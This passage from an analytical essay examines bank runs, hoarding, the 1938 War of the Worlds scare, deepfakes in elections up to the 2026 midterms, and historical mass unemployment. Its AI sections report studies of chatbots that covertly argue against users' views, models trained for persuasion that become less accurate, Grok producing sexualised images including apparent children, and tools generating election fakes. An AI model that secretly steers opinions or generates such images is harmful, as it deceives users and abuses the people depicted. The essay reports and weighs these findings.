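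On Sunday 12 March the government guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank in New York, which regulators had closed that day. According to The Week's *Fed says it will review supervision of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), the Federal Reserve also offered to lend to banks against their bonds, and the Treasury set aside $25 billion for possible losses. In the model's terms, the loans meant a bank no longer had to sell for 1 what would later be worth 2. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, reported that the unusual outflows stopped on 14 March, after only two days of heavy withdrawals.

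The formal guarantee covered only two banks, so depositors elsewhere must have inferred that the government would probably protect them too. Unlike the guarantee in the model, this one cost money, because the banks' assets had lost value. The government initially put the cost of protecting uninsured depositors at about $16 billion and charged it to other banks. Such a rescue also gives large depositors less reason to avoid badly run banks, which is the main argument against guaranteeing all deposits.

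### Petrol after the Colonial Pipeline attack

On 7 May 2021 criminals locked some of the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carried nearly half of the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution and restarted it on 12 May. The attack directly interrupted the flow of fuel for less than a week, and the system had fuel stored at many points along the route.

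GasBuddy, a firm that tracks petrol prices, estimated that demand in five south-eastern states on Monday 10 May was about 40 per cent higher than on the previous Monday. At the worst point, more than 16,000 stations had no fuel, and around seven in ten stations in Charlotte, North Carolina, were dry. Drivers also queued in Florida, although most of that state's petrol arrives by ship.

Very little hoarding can empty a petrol station. Suppose drivers have 50-litre tanks and normally refill them every ten days, when a quarter of the fuel is left. They buy 37.5 litres each time, or 3.75 litres a day on average, and the average tank is about five-eighths full. If they all top up on the same day, they buy an average of nearly 19 litres each, which is five days' sales, even if nobody fills a spare can.

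Some people did fill cans, and a few used plastic bags, which the federal consumer safety agency had to warn the public against. Using bags comes closer to panic than anything depositors did, since a bag of petrol in a car endangers everyone near it, but it was a small part of the extra demand.

Jennifer Granholm, the energy secretary, told drivers there was no more reason to hoard petrol than there had been to hoard toilet paper a year earlier. She was right about the country as a whole, but a driver in Charlotte who believed her and waited might have found the local station empty. A promise to depositors works because a government can always create dollars, but nobody could promise fuel at a particular pump. Thousands of stations were still dry a week after the pipeline restarted.

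### Pasta, soap and toilet paper in March 2020

In March 2020 only 3 per cent of British shoppers who bought dry pasta, and 6 per cent of those who bought liquid soap, took home extraordinary quantities, according to the market research firm Kantar, which tracks the shopping of a large panel of households. Yet newspapers blamed empty shelves on selfish hoarders, and shops limited how many of each item a customer could buy. Grocery sales in the four weeks to 22 March were about a fifth higher than a year earlier. The average household had spent £63 more, roughly the cost of five extra days of groceries.

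Martin O'Connell, Áureo de Paula and Kate Smith (2021) examined similar British records day by day. Demand for food staples and household supplies jumped in the days before the lockdown, mainly because more households than usual bought them. The amount each household bought per trip rose only slightly. If the share of households buying pasta in a week rises from a fifth to two-fifths, sales double even if each household buys its usual packet. Limits on each purchase were therefore unlikely to keep the shelves full.

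Hoarders may still have had some effect. If 3 per cent of pasta buyers took five times the normal amount and everyone else bought as usual, the hoarders would have taken about 13 per cent of the pasta. Hoarders may also be less willing to scan their purchases for a market research firm, so the data could understate how much they bought. But hoarding would have had to be several times greater than in this example to explain the empty shelves without the many small purchases.

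Some of the extra buying met a real need rather than stockpiling, because people who had eaten lunch and used the toilet at work or school were about to do both at home. The American paper company Georgia-Pacific estimated that a household with everyone at home all day would use about 40 per cent more toilet paper. Factories made office toilet paper in different sizes and sold it through different suppliers, so a surplus in empty offices could not quickly restock the shops.

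O'Connell and colleagues found that demand rose most among wealthier households. People lost out if they couldn't afford to buy ahead or, like nurses coming off a shift, couldn't get to a shop in the morning. This was unfair and upsetting, but most shops had restocked the basics within weeks.

### What makes a run possible

A run requires a stock that can run out, an advantage for those who get there first, and some sign of what other people are doing, such as a queue at a petrol station, a photograph of an empty shelf or a bank's falling share price. Bad news about the stock makes a run more likely, but a false rumour can be enough if people think that others will believe it.

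These conditions explain why runs are common in banking and rare in the other disasters. Nobody gets more electricity by hurrying during a power cut. In the Blitz, most Londoners did not use the communal shelters, so there was little reason to fight for a place. The scarce smallpox vaccine in the Dark Winter exercise, by contrast, met all three conditions.

Fires fit this pattern less well. People have the same incentive to rush for an exit that is about to close as they do to withdraw money from a failing bank, yet the patrons of the Beverly Hills Supper Club lined up. One possible reason is that people in a burning room can see whom they would have to push aside, while depositors using their phones never see the customers who withdraw too late. If so, runs should be worse when people act alone and at a distance, although no one has tested this properly across cases as different as fires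 and bank runs.

### Rumours written by AI

False rumours could start runs before AI. In May 2019 customers of Metro Bank queued at branches in west London to empty their safe-deposit boxes, after a rumour spread on WhatsApp that the bank was about to fail. The bank survived. It had admitted to a serious accounting error a few months before, which made the rumour easier to believe.

In February 2025 two British organisations, Say No to Disinfo and Fenimore Harper, published a study of how AI could mass-produce such rumours. Cyprus Mail's *AI generated content raises risks of more bank runs UK study shows* (2025) describes fake news stories claiming that customers' money was unsafe, and joking memes about a bank's security, which an attacker could spread through paid advertisements. Of the 500 people the researchers polled, a third said they were extremely likely to move their money after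 seeing such material, and another 27 per cent said somewhat likely, according to Tech Monitor. The researchers projected from this that £10 of advertising could move up to £1 million in deposits.

The projection of at least 405 people moving their money for every 1,000 advertisements is much too high. It would be right if everybody who said "extremely likely" did so, along with a quarter of those who said "somewhat likely". But people scroll past most advertisements, and moving a bank account is a nuisance. British deposit insurance also covered £85,000 per person at the time, and has covered £120,000 since December 2025, so most customers have nothing to gain by joining a run. The danger is greater for a bank with real losses and large uninsured depositors, and an attacker would do better to target a few hundred finance directors than the public.

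Fakes can briefly move markets, as a false picture of an explosion near the Pentagon did in May 2023, but nobody seems to have documented a fake causing a bank run.

### AI agents as depositors

Regulators have lately worried more about AI agents, programs that can act on a customer's behalf, than about rumours. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, discussed them in a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*. An agent might move a customer's deposits automatically when it detects a better interest rate or a sign of trouble, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Barr said large banks had already found agents trying to act in retail accounts without verifiable authorisation. He was also concerned that runs could take place within minutes, according to Now Finance's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告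 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026).

The hundred-depositor example shows why this might matter. Suppose half the depositors never look at their accounts and leave their money in place whatever the news. At most 50 people can then withdraw early, and those who wait get at least 1.5, so the attentive half have no reason to run. Inattentive customers therefore help keep a bank stable. If every depositor instead has an agent that watches the bank all day, all hundred can withdraw and a run becomes possible again.

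Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reports that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make it unlikely that AI agents will move large amounts of consumers' money out of banks any time soon. Companies may adopt agents sooner, and they hold most of the large uninsured deposits. For insured households, agents are more likely to move savings in search of better interest rates, which would raise banks' costs without causing a run.

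Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, tested how language models behave as depositors. The fifteen depositors in each simulated bank were all run by the same model and could stay or withdraw in each of twelve rounds. The bank was sound if they stayed, but it failed in 27 of 35 trials. It failed in every trial with four of the seven models and survived every trial with a DeepSeek model.

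When depositors could form a coalition whose members promised not to withdraw without notice, the failure rate fell to 26 per cent. Paying depositors to promise to stay worked less well, partly because the payments used up the bank's resources. The most important factor was many depositors committing in the early rounds, before withdrawals began to prompt more withdrawals.

These failure rates are probably too high for real banks. The researchers chose conditions in which a run was likely if depositors failed to coordinate, and they say that their results are not forecasts. There was also no deposit insurance. In each round, the models stated a probability of withdrawing, and a random draw decided whether they did. A depositor that puts the probability at only 5 per cent in every round has a 46 per cent chance of withdrawing at some point in twelve rounds, so even fairly calm depositors would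 drain the bank. The differences between models are more informative, because they suggest that a bank's safety could depend on which company's agent its customers use.

Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, used a language model to simulate depositors who read each other's posts on a network modelled on Twitter. Denser connections made runs more likely and faster. Trouble spread abruptly from one bank to another once the rate at which information passed between their depositors reached about 10 per cent. A model in which depositors react to each other's posts is almost bound to produce results in this direction, and Rajan and Ruaño call theirs a proof of concept, not a calibrated forecast.

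Agents could also act alike because they share a model. Barr made this point about traders, who may respond the same way to new information if they rely on a few systems trained on similar data. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in June 2026 that AI could amplify market volatility, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. If that volatility caused a bank's share price to fall suddenly, its depositors' agents would have another signal to act on.

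Barr's proposed safeguards include checking that a customer has consented to each action and placing technical limits on what agents can do. These would slow a run but would not remove the reason for it. In 2023 regulators had a weekend to design a guarantee, because the main American payment system for large transfers was closed until Monday. FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment service, has operated around the clock since July 2023. If customers' agents can move large deposits through such a service on a Saturday night, the authorities will need to decide in advance whom they would guarantee.

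## Fabricated media, from a 1938 radio play to deepfakes

Many people have feared that a convincing fabrication could make a whole country panic, and their usual example is a radio play. On the evening of Sunday 30 October 1938, the American network CBS broadcast Orson Welles's adaptation of *The War of the Worlds*, H. G. Wells's novel about a Martian invasion. Much of the first half sounded like a dance-music programme interrupted by news flashes, in which reporters described a landing in New Jersey. The media historian W. Joseph Campbell quotes several of the next day's headlines, including "Radio Listeners in Panic, Taking War Drama as Fact".

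### Counting the panic of 1938

Hadley Cantril, then a young psychologist at Princeton, wrote the classic study of the broadcast, *The Invasion from Mars* (1940). He reported that the play had frightened at least a million people. He thought several thousand of them had run into the streets, driven away or called the police to ask how to escape.

Cantril estimated that the play frightened about 1.2 million listeners. He multiplied an estimated audience of six million by two results from a national poll, in which 28 per cent of those who had heard the play said they had taken it for news, and 70 per cent of that group said it had frightened or disturbed them.

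The audience size is the weakest part of this calculation. The pollsters interviewed people six weeks after the broadcast, when it had been widely reported, and 12 per cent claimed to have heard it, which implies almost 12 million listeners. Fewer than four million had tuned in to Welles's programme the week before, according to a passage quoted on the blog And Now the Screaming Starts. Cantril's six million was a compromise between the two figures. According to the Star Tribune's *'War of the Worlds'*, the ratings company Hooper surveyed households by telephone that evening and found that 98 per cent of Americans were listening to something else or to nothing. Two per cent of a population of 130 million is 2.6 million, and applying Cantril's percentages to that audience gives about 500,000 frightened people.

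Being frightened is also different from panicking. In an interview for Big Think's *Halloween's Media Myth*, Campbell points out that Cantril's 1.2 million covers anyone who felt "frightened", "disturbed" or "excited", and that Cantril never defined these words. Others made the figure sound more dramatic when they repeated it. Time's *Anatomy of a Panic*, a review of Cantril's book, described the 1.2 million as people who "ran for the exits", looked down the road for Martians or otherwise behaved oddly.

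Cantril's long interviews cannot show how many people panicked, because his team chose most of the 135 interviewees for having been upset by the play. This was a sensible way to learn why some listeners believed it was real. But the historian A. Brad Schwartz, who read 1,400 letters from listeners about the broadcast, also accuses Cantril of ignoring survey data from people who had known it was fiction, according to The Daily Beast's *The War of the Worlds Panic Is a Myth*.

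Records made at the time show little sign of panic. Socolow, in *The Hyped Panic Over 'War of the Worlds'*, found that nobody died, that emergency rooms were no busier than usual, and that calls to the police rose in only a few places. Callers did jam telephone lines in New York and some other cities, but most were probably looking for information. Pooley and Socolow (2018), in *When Historians Traffic in Fake News*, estimate on a generous reading that fewer than 50 Americans were frightened enough to flee outside, and some of those may have been reacting to a worried relative's telephone call. Others may have fled briefly and never told anyone, so the true number could be several times higher, though still tiny.

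According to Poynter's *Threatened by radio, newspapers exaggerated War of the Worlds panic*, Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow blame newspapers for exaggerating the panic, since they had lost advertising to radio and had a motive for making it look dangerous. Editors could have overestimated the panic even without that motive. In a country of 130 million, a news agency that asks its bureaus for frightened people will find enough to fill a page. Every story may be true, but the page won't show how many people were not frightened. Reporters at the *Long Island Daily Press* telephoned 50 households that night and found four listening to the play, none of them upset.

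Another version of the play did end in deaths. In February 1949 a radio station in Quito, Ecuador, broadcast a local adaptation without telling listeners that it was fiction. Frightened people filled the streets. When the station admitted the truth, a crowd attacked and burned the building it shared with a newspaper, and several people died. The crowd set the fire out of anger at the station, not while fleeing in fear, but the broadcast had caused both emotions.

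### Forecasts about deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic image, video or audio recording, made with AI, of something that did not happen. In early 2018 the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron warned of fake videos in which emergency officials announce a missile strike on Los Angeles or an epidemic in New York, "provoking panic and worse". That July Senator Marco Rubio said that a realistic fake video could "throw our country into tremendous crisis". By January 2024 experts in the World Economic Forum's annual survey had ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years.

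Other forecasts warned of gradual harm. The technologist Aviv Ovadya worried in 2018 about "reality apathy", in which people faced with endless fakes stop trying to find out what is true. Chesney and Citron also coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake.

Something like the missile scenario had already happened in Hawaii. On 13 January 2018 a state employee mistakenly sent an alert to phones across the islands, warning of an incoming ballistic missile and saying that it was not a drill. Officials took 38 minutes to send a correction. The alert was at least as convincing as a deepfake could be, because it came from the real authorities through the real system. People wept, telephoned their families, searched for confirmation and took shelter in bathrooms and garages. Some drove dangerously fast, but there were no reports of deadly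 rushes.

In March 2022, three weeks into the Russian invasion, hackers placed a deepfake of President Volodymyr Zelensky on a Ukrainian news website. In it he told his soldiers to lay down their arms. The fake was crude, the government had warned people to expect one, and Zelensky quickly posted a genuine video in reply. No unit is known to have surrendered because of it.

On the morning of 22 May 2023 a fabricated picture of black smoke, supposedly from an explosion near the Pentagon, spread on Twitter. One account that shared it had a paid verification badge and a name that suggested a link to the news agency Bloomberg. The Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell about 80 points, or roughly a quarter of a per cent, between 10:06 and 10:10 and recovered by 10:13. The local fire department announced that there had been no explosion.

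In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a single sentence reporting that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Share prices fell by about one per cent, about four times as much as in 2023, and recovered within minutes. Traders and trading programs seem to have reacted more to a trusted source than to a realistic picture.

### The elections of 2024

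More than sixty countries held national elections in 2024, which made it a good year to test the forecasts. The best-known American fake came in January, when thousands of New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. A political consultant had commissioned the recording, which cost about $150 to make. Regulators later fined him $6 million.

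In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases in *Wired* magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. They reported that half involved no intent to deceive. Venezuelan journalists, for example, used AI presenters to read the news so that the government could not identify and punish them. For each deceptive case, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making a similar fake without AI, which was usually modest. They also cited a count by the News Literacy Project, an American education charity, in which simple fakes, such as a misleading caption or a slowed-down video, were about seven times as common as AI-made ones.

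Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that demand for misinformation limits its effect more than supply does. Most people who share a fake already agree with its message, so making fakes cheaper to produce or more realistic changes few minds. The argument is persuasive, but the database they used can include only fakes that somebody noticed, so it may be missing the most successful ones.

The most drastic event of the year, which involved no deepfake, came on 6 December 2024, when Romania's constitutional court annulled the presidential election two days before the final round. The court acted on intelligence reports about a coordinated TikTok campaign for Călin Georgescu, the surprise winner of the first round. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending, so the judges had grounds for concern, but nobody had shown how many votes the videos had changed.

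### The American midterms of 2026

Campaigns used AI far more openly in 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found only $50,000 of spending on AI-made ads in the 2024 cycle. In late May 2026, its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* put the new total at $19.7 million or more, about one per cent of all advertising in the cycle so far. By early September the group had found 164 ads worth just under $80 million. In October the count reached 220 ads and more than $137 million, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026). After the vote, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) gave a total of $187 million and reported that 90 per cent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

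These totals are too low because researchers found the ads by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and looking for obviously synthetic pictures (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). More than 70 per cent of AI campaign videos had no disclaimer, according to a report covered in Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). The 2024 count was probably too low as well, so the 3,000-fold growth figure is unreliable, but spending clearly rose enormously.

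Many of the ads were closer to cartoons than to forgeries. One showed a Republican candidate for governor embracing Hillary Clinton, and another showed a Democratic Senate candidate laughing at cards that praised the attacks of 11 September. More realistic ads targeted James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. According to *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (Walker, 2026), his opponent, Ken Paxton, ran an ad in which an AI-generated Talarico delivered remarks that the real one had made, with some wording altered and some context missing. Another group ran ads showing invented events. In one, according to PolitiFact, an AI-generated Talarico called Jesus "a radical feminist".

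Republicans lost both houses of Congress, which is hard to reconcile with fears that whoever used the most deepfakes would control the result. The loss does not prove that the ads failed, since the party might have done worse without them. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, told Walker that Paxton might have done better to simply quote Talarico's real words, because AI itself had become unpopular with voters.

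*After the Vote*, by the social media monitoring company Open Measures, is the best account of what people did after the election. On election day, 3 November, thousands of accounts spread reports of power cuts and faulty machines at polling stations and suggested that someone had arranged them to stop Republicans voting. That night many of the same accounts claimed that the reported totals were statistically implausible. The rumours led to no disruptive protests and faded after President Trump told the *New York Times* that he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results.

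Few of these rumours needed fabricated evidence. Power cuts and machine errors happen at every large election, and the rumours gave them a sinister explanation. Researchers at the University of Washington had already found that false election rumours emerge mostly from how people interpret ambiguous events, not from outright deception (*UW researchers explore the how and why*). Better tools for making fake videos add little to such rumours.

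### Leaders' cues and public gullibility

Rumours of fraud were plentiful in the US elections of 2020, 2024 and 2026, but they led to mass disorder only when the losing leader endorsed them, which suggests that the public's gullibility was not the main cause. In 2020 Trump rejected his defeat, and on 6 January 2021 a crowd of his supporters stormed the Capitol. In 2024 some people on the losing side spread rumours of fraud, but Kamala Harris conceded the next day, and Votebeat (2024) judged that the complaints were unlikely to lead to any official response. In 2026 Trump accepted the result and most Republicans did not question it, although *Democrats won big in the midterms* (Parks, 2026) describes him as having claimed widespread fraud for ten years.

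Three elections are too few to prove the point, and they differ in other ways. The Democrats won by wide margins in 2026, and it is hard to believe that someone stole hundreds of separate contests. There was also no single ceremony for a crowd to interrupt, like the count of electoral votes in January 2021. Open Measures judged the volume of rumours from the posts it monitored, but posts, like the newspaper anecdotes of 1938, are a poor measure of how many people believe something.

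Trump later shared posts suggesting that the elections had not been honest, but these gained little traction and did not revive the rumours, which suggests that his supporters did not simply believe whatever he told them. Some users responded with hostility because they doubted that he would do anything about the supposed fraud. Most likely, a leader's words matter partly as a signal of whether protest will achieve anything, and by mid-November few people thought it would.

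Officials had prepared for worse, and some had contributed to the tension. Before the vote, the federal government sent a record number of election monitors, sued unsuccessfully over ballot counting and offered a $1 million reward for tips about fraud. Other Republicans tried to ease the tension. The day after the election, an Arizona county official told his party that election denialism had to stop, according to News From The States' *Election denialism losing steam as Trump flip flops on accepting midterm results* (2026).

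### What experiments show about belief and persuasion

In an experiment with 5,750 Americans, Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger found that nearly half of those who saw a deepfake video of a fabricated political scandal believed it. People were just as likely to believe the same story as a written headline or an audio recording. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020) showed 2,005 British adults a deepfake of Barack Obama. About 16 per cent believed it and 33 per cent were unsure, and the unsure group trusted news on social media less. Both teams used the technology of several years ago, so more people might believe the deepfakes of 2026. However, the written headlines had no technical flaws to give them away, and people were no more likely to believe them than the videos.

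Voters can also believe that a politician said something without changing their vote. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on campaign advertising and contact with voters in American general elections, and their best estimate of the average persuasive effect was zero. An ad with a synthetic candidate would have to be much more persuasive than ordinary ads to matter.

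Talking to a chatbot persuades people more than advertising does. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,000 Americans talk to a chatbot before the 2024 election. A chatbot that argued for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of earlier video ads. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 British adults and found that further training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive but made their claims less accurate. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

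People in those experiments had agreed to discuss the subject. Yamil Velez, Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested a more worrying case in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), an experiment with 3,160 people. Their chatbot secretly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks it had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single, openly persuasive conversation.

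The most likely reason for the difference is that people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot unprompted, so they encountered the hidden arguments rarely and in passing. A company that secretly steered its chatbot would therefore have much less influence than the 21-point figure suggests. But more than a billion people use AI, and candidates sometimes win by less than a point. Even an effect that small could decide a close election without anyone noticing, though it could not cause panic or breakdown.

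### The liar's dividend

Fakes also help people with something to hide, because they make genuine evidence easier to dismiss. Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Walker that this is the main harm of AI media, rather than people being fooled by fakes. In August 2024 Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a Harris rally in Detroit was generated by AI, although thousands of people had been there.

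Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians benefit from dismissing true stories as misinformation, in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a real politician's scandal, and some then saw a statement in which the politician called the story misinformation. When the scandal appeared as a written report, politicians who made this claim kept more support than those who said nothing or apologised. When there was a video, the claim helped little. The experiments took place when convincing fake video was still rare, so denying video evidence may be becoming more effective.

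In Gabon, a genuine video contributed to an attempted coup. President Ali Bongo had been ill abroad for months when the government released his New Year address for 2019. He looked stiff and strange, and opponents suggested that the video was a deepfake. A week later, soldiers seized the national radio station and cited the address as a reason to doubt that he could govern. The coup failed within hours. Later analysis found no good evidence that the video was fake. The government had been secretive about his health, so people had reason to distrust it even without deepfakes.

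John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow (2022) found that telling people about deepfakes did not help them spot fakes but did lead them to disbelieve genuine political videos. An official who exaggerates the danger of deepfakes may therefore cause some of the damage the warning was meant to prevent.

### Violence, fraud and sexual abuse

Fabrications have sometimes led to violence. In India in 2018, mobs killed more than twenty people after WhatsApp messages warned of gangs kidnapping children. One widely shared video appeared to show a man on a motorcycle snatching a child. It was a child-safety film from Karachi, made misleading simply by cutting the ending, in which the actors return the boy. The violence came close to panic in the strict sense, because people killed strangers out of fear for their children.

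In July 2024 a teenager murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, in the north of England. False reports online gave him a Muslim name and described him as an asylum seeker, and riots spread to towns across the country. Police had not named him because of his age. On 1 August a judge allowed the press to name him, a British-born 17-year-old, but the worst riots came that weekend, when crowds attacked hotels housing asylum seekers. The rumour helped start the disorder, but many rioters did not need to believe it to continue.

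The most common harms from fabricated media don't involve crowds. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call in which the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues were all deepfakes. The employee then made 15 transfers worth about $25 million. The fraud depended on the employee staying calm and cooperating.

Sexual deepfakes affect far more people. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96 per cent of them pornographic and made without consent. In early 2025 the child-protection charity Thorn reported that about one in seventeen of the young Americans it surveyed had been a target of such images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, made about 3 million sexualised images of people in eleven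 days around the new year of 2026. About 23,000 of them appeared to show children. The estimate extrapolates from a sample, but even a tenth of that number would mean many victims. Forecasters who saw deepfakes mainly as a threat to elections overlooked the harm they were already doing to women and girls.

### Could the effects be cumulative or hidden?

Those who still fear a breakdown can reply that researchers count only the fakes they detect. Abdiaziz Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, tested popular AI tools between February and August 2026 (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). They found that every tool produced convincing false material, including a picture of someone stuffing ballots into a drop box, and that most chatbots failed to recognise such fakes, even their own. In October 2026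 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who had placed almost 100 false news stories in real publications under the names of seven invented reporters, but nobody knows how many similar operations escaped notice.

Riots, bank runs and surrenders would be noticed even if nobody detected the fakes that caused them. Undetected fakes therefore do not weaken the finding that there was no panic or breakdown in 2026, but they do weaken any claim that deepfakes changed no votes. In Slovakia, a fake recording in which the opposition leader Michal Šimečka appeared to discuss how to rig the vote spread two days before the election of September 2023, during a legal ban on campaigning. His party lost by about five points after polls had shown a close race. Researchers have found no good evidence that the recording decided the result, but nobody ran a survey that could have ruled it out.

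The second part of the reply is that small effects add up. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people rate a false headline as more accurate when they have seen it before. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher who studies misinformation, told Walker that bad feelings about a politician may persist even after viewers recognise an ad as synthetic. Velez and colleagues ran the most direct test of slow accumulation so far and found very little. But their study lasted only eight weeks and participants used one chatbot on one issue, while a voter may see fakes for decades.

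A cumulative effect of fabricated media would probably show up in public trust. The Center for Transparent and Trusted Elections (2026) surveyed 11,406 eligible American voters a year after the 2024 election. Sixty per cent trusted the national vote count, down from 77 per cent just after that election and 70 per cent just before it. AI may have contributed, but the partisan gap had closed when Trump won and trust has changed quickly with political events, which suggests that what politicians do and say matters more than the slow spread of fakes. Chatbots could not have had much direct influence on voters either. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that only 8 per cent of American adults had used one for information about the 2026 election.

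Rumours that fail in one election can also return in a later one. Votebeat traced many of the right-wing theories about Dominion voting machines in 2020 to allegations by left-leaning activists in Georgia two years earlier. A candidate who loses in 2028 and refuses to concede could revive the rumours of 2026 and illustrate them with far better fakes.

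## Mass job loss before AI

Unemployment is a much slower shock than fakes and rumours, which cause trouble within hours or days, if they cause any. People who lose their jobs spend their savings first, then wear out their clothes, and some are still out of work ten years later. They have no reason to flee in panic. Yet mass unemployment helped to destroy German democracy, while bombed civilians in Britain, Germany and Japan did not overthrow their governments.

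Caprettini and Voth (2020) note in *Rage against the Machines* that economists from Marx to Keynes predicted that machines would take people's jobs and that political instability would follow. Machines caused the job losses in the oldest of the four cases below. In the other three, the cause was a closed factory, a depression or foreign competition, but people still had to live with the loss.

### Captain Swing, 1830

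English farm labourers used to spend the winter threshing, beating grain with a flail to separate it from the husks. The work provided up to half of their winter income. After about 1810 more and more farmers bought threshing machines, and a worker with a horse-powered machine could do the work of five. On 28 August 1830 a crowd of 400 labourers in Kent destroyed a threshing machine. Over the next two years there were more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities in 45 counties. Rioters sent farmers threatening letters signed "Captain Swing", an invented name.

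Caprettini and Voth tested whether the machines caused the riots by comparing 9,674 parishes. They located machines through advertisements in 60 regional newspapers, such as notices of farm sales, and through official surveys of agriculture. Riots broke out in 26.1 per cent of the parishes with a recorded machine and in 13.6 per cent of those without one.

This comparison could mislead, because farmers who feared a riot may have avoided buying a machine. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Threshing by machine was worth the cost only for wheat, which was hard to grow on England's heavy clay. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines and half as many riots as parishes with no heavy soil. Soil type had made no difference to unrest in earlier decades, so wheat-growing areas were probably not more rebellious to begin with.

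The soil method implies that each extra machine caused about 6.5 riots, which seems far too many when the average parish had 0.3. The estimate is probably too high because most machines never appeared in the newspapers. Rioters attacked machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had advertised one. If each recorded machine stands for about nine real ones, the effect falls to roughly 0.7 riots per machine, which is still large.

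The link was a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town, probably because labourers there could leave for other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth call both results suggestive because they could not use the soil method on the smaller groups of parishes.

Public order broke down in parts of the countryside until the army restored it, and the courts passed 252 death sentences, most of which the authorities commuted. But the rioters were seeking higher wages and winter work, not panicking. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged them the most successful machine-breakers of the century, because many farmers did not bring the machines back for years. The riots may also have contributed to political reform. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) found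 that constituencies near the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831, a year before the Great Reform Act extended the vote.

### Marienthal, 1931 to 1932

A century later, Austrian socialists were arguing about whether long unemployment made workers revolutionary or apathetic. Otto Bauer, the leader of the Social Democrats, suggested that a group of young researchers from Vienna settle the question in Marienthal, a village of about 1,500 people whose textile factory had closed. They worked there from November 1931 to May 1932, according to the University of Graz's *The Marienthal Study*. Ten psychologists gained the villagers' trust through practical help such as handing out clothes, teaching sewing and arranging medical consultations.

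*Marienthal*, a 1933 book by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel (English edition, Routledge), describes how people responded when a factory closed. Most families lived on unemployment relief worth about a quarter of normal wages. At first, some women panicked in the everyday sense of the word, ran up debts and could not believe that their neighbours were in the same position. After a few months people became calmer, and then inactive.

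Library loans fell by 49 per cent in two years, although the library had stopped charging for them. The Social Democrats' main newspaper lost 60 per cent of its subscribers, even though it offered the unemployed a very low price. The party lost a third of its members. People went on voting, which the law required, and the Social Democrats' share fell only from 80 per cent in 1929 to 79 per cent in 1932. The researchers watched the main street from a hidden window and saw that two-thirds of the men stopped at least twice as they walked along it. Few of the women did, because they still had households to run.

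Hostility became more personal. The number of villagers who denounced others for working while on relief rose from 9 in 1928–29 to 28 in 1930–31, and 21 of the later accusations were unfounded. Titmuss noticed that the British unemployed of the 1930s had met with less sympathy than the bombed families of 1940.

Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel sorted the village's families by attitude and compared their incomes. They counted each child as a fraction of an adult.

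| Attitude | Share of families | Monthly income per adult |
|---|---|---|
| Unbroken: still made plans and looked for work | 23% | 34 schillings |
| Resigned: kept the household in order but expected nothing | 70% | 30 schillings |
| In despair: kept the household in order but had lost all hope | 2% | 25 schillings |
| Apathetic: had let the home and children go | 5% | 19 schillings |

About five schillings a month often separated one group from the next, and relief payments shrank the longer a person was out of work. In *An unemployed village*, Lazarsfeld (1932) therefore expected a psychological collapse. He put the share of broken people at 39 per cent, far above the book's 7 per cent. His figures closely match those for the hundred neediest families, whom the researchers had visited first, so he was probably describing them rather than the whole village.

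Marienthal is a clear case of slow harm. Some of the most energetic villagers had already left, which makes those who stayed look more passive, but only about 60 people had emigrated, too few to explain the general resignation.

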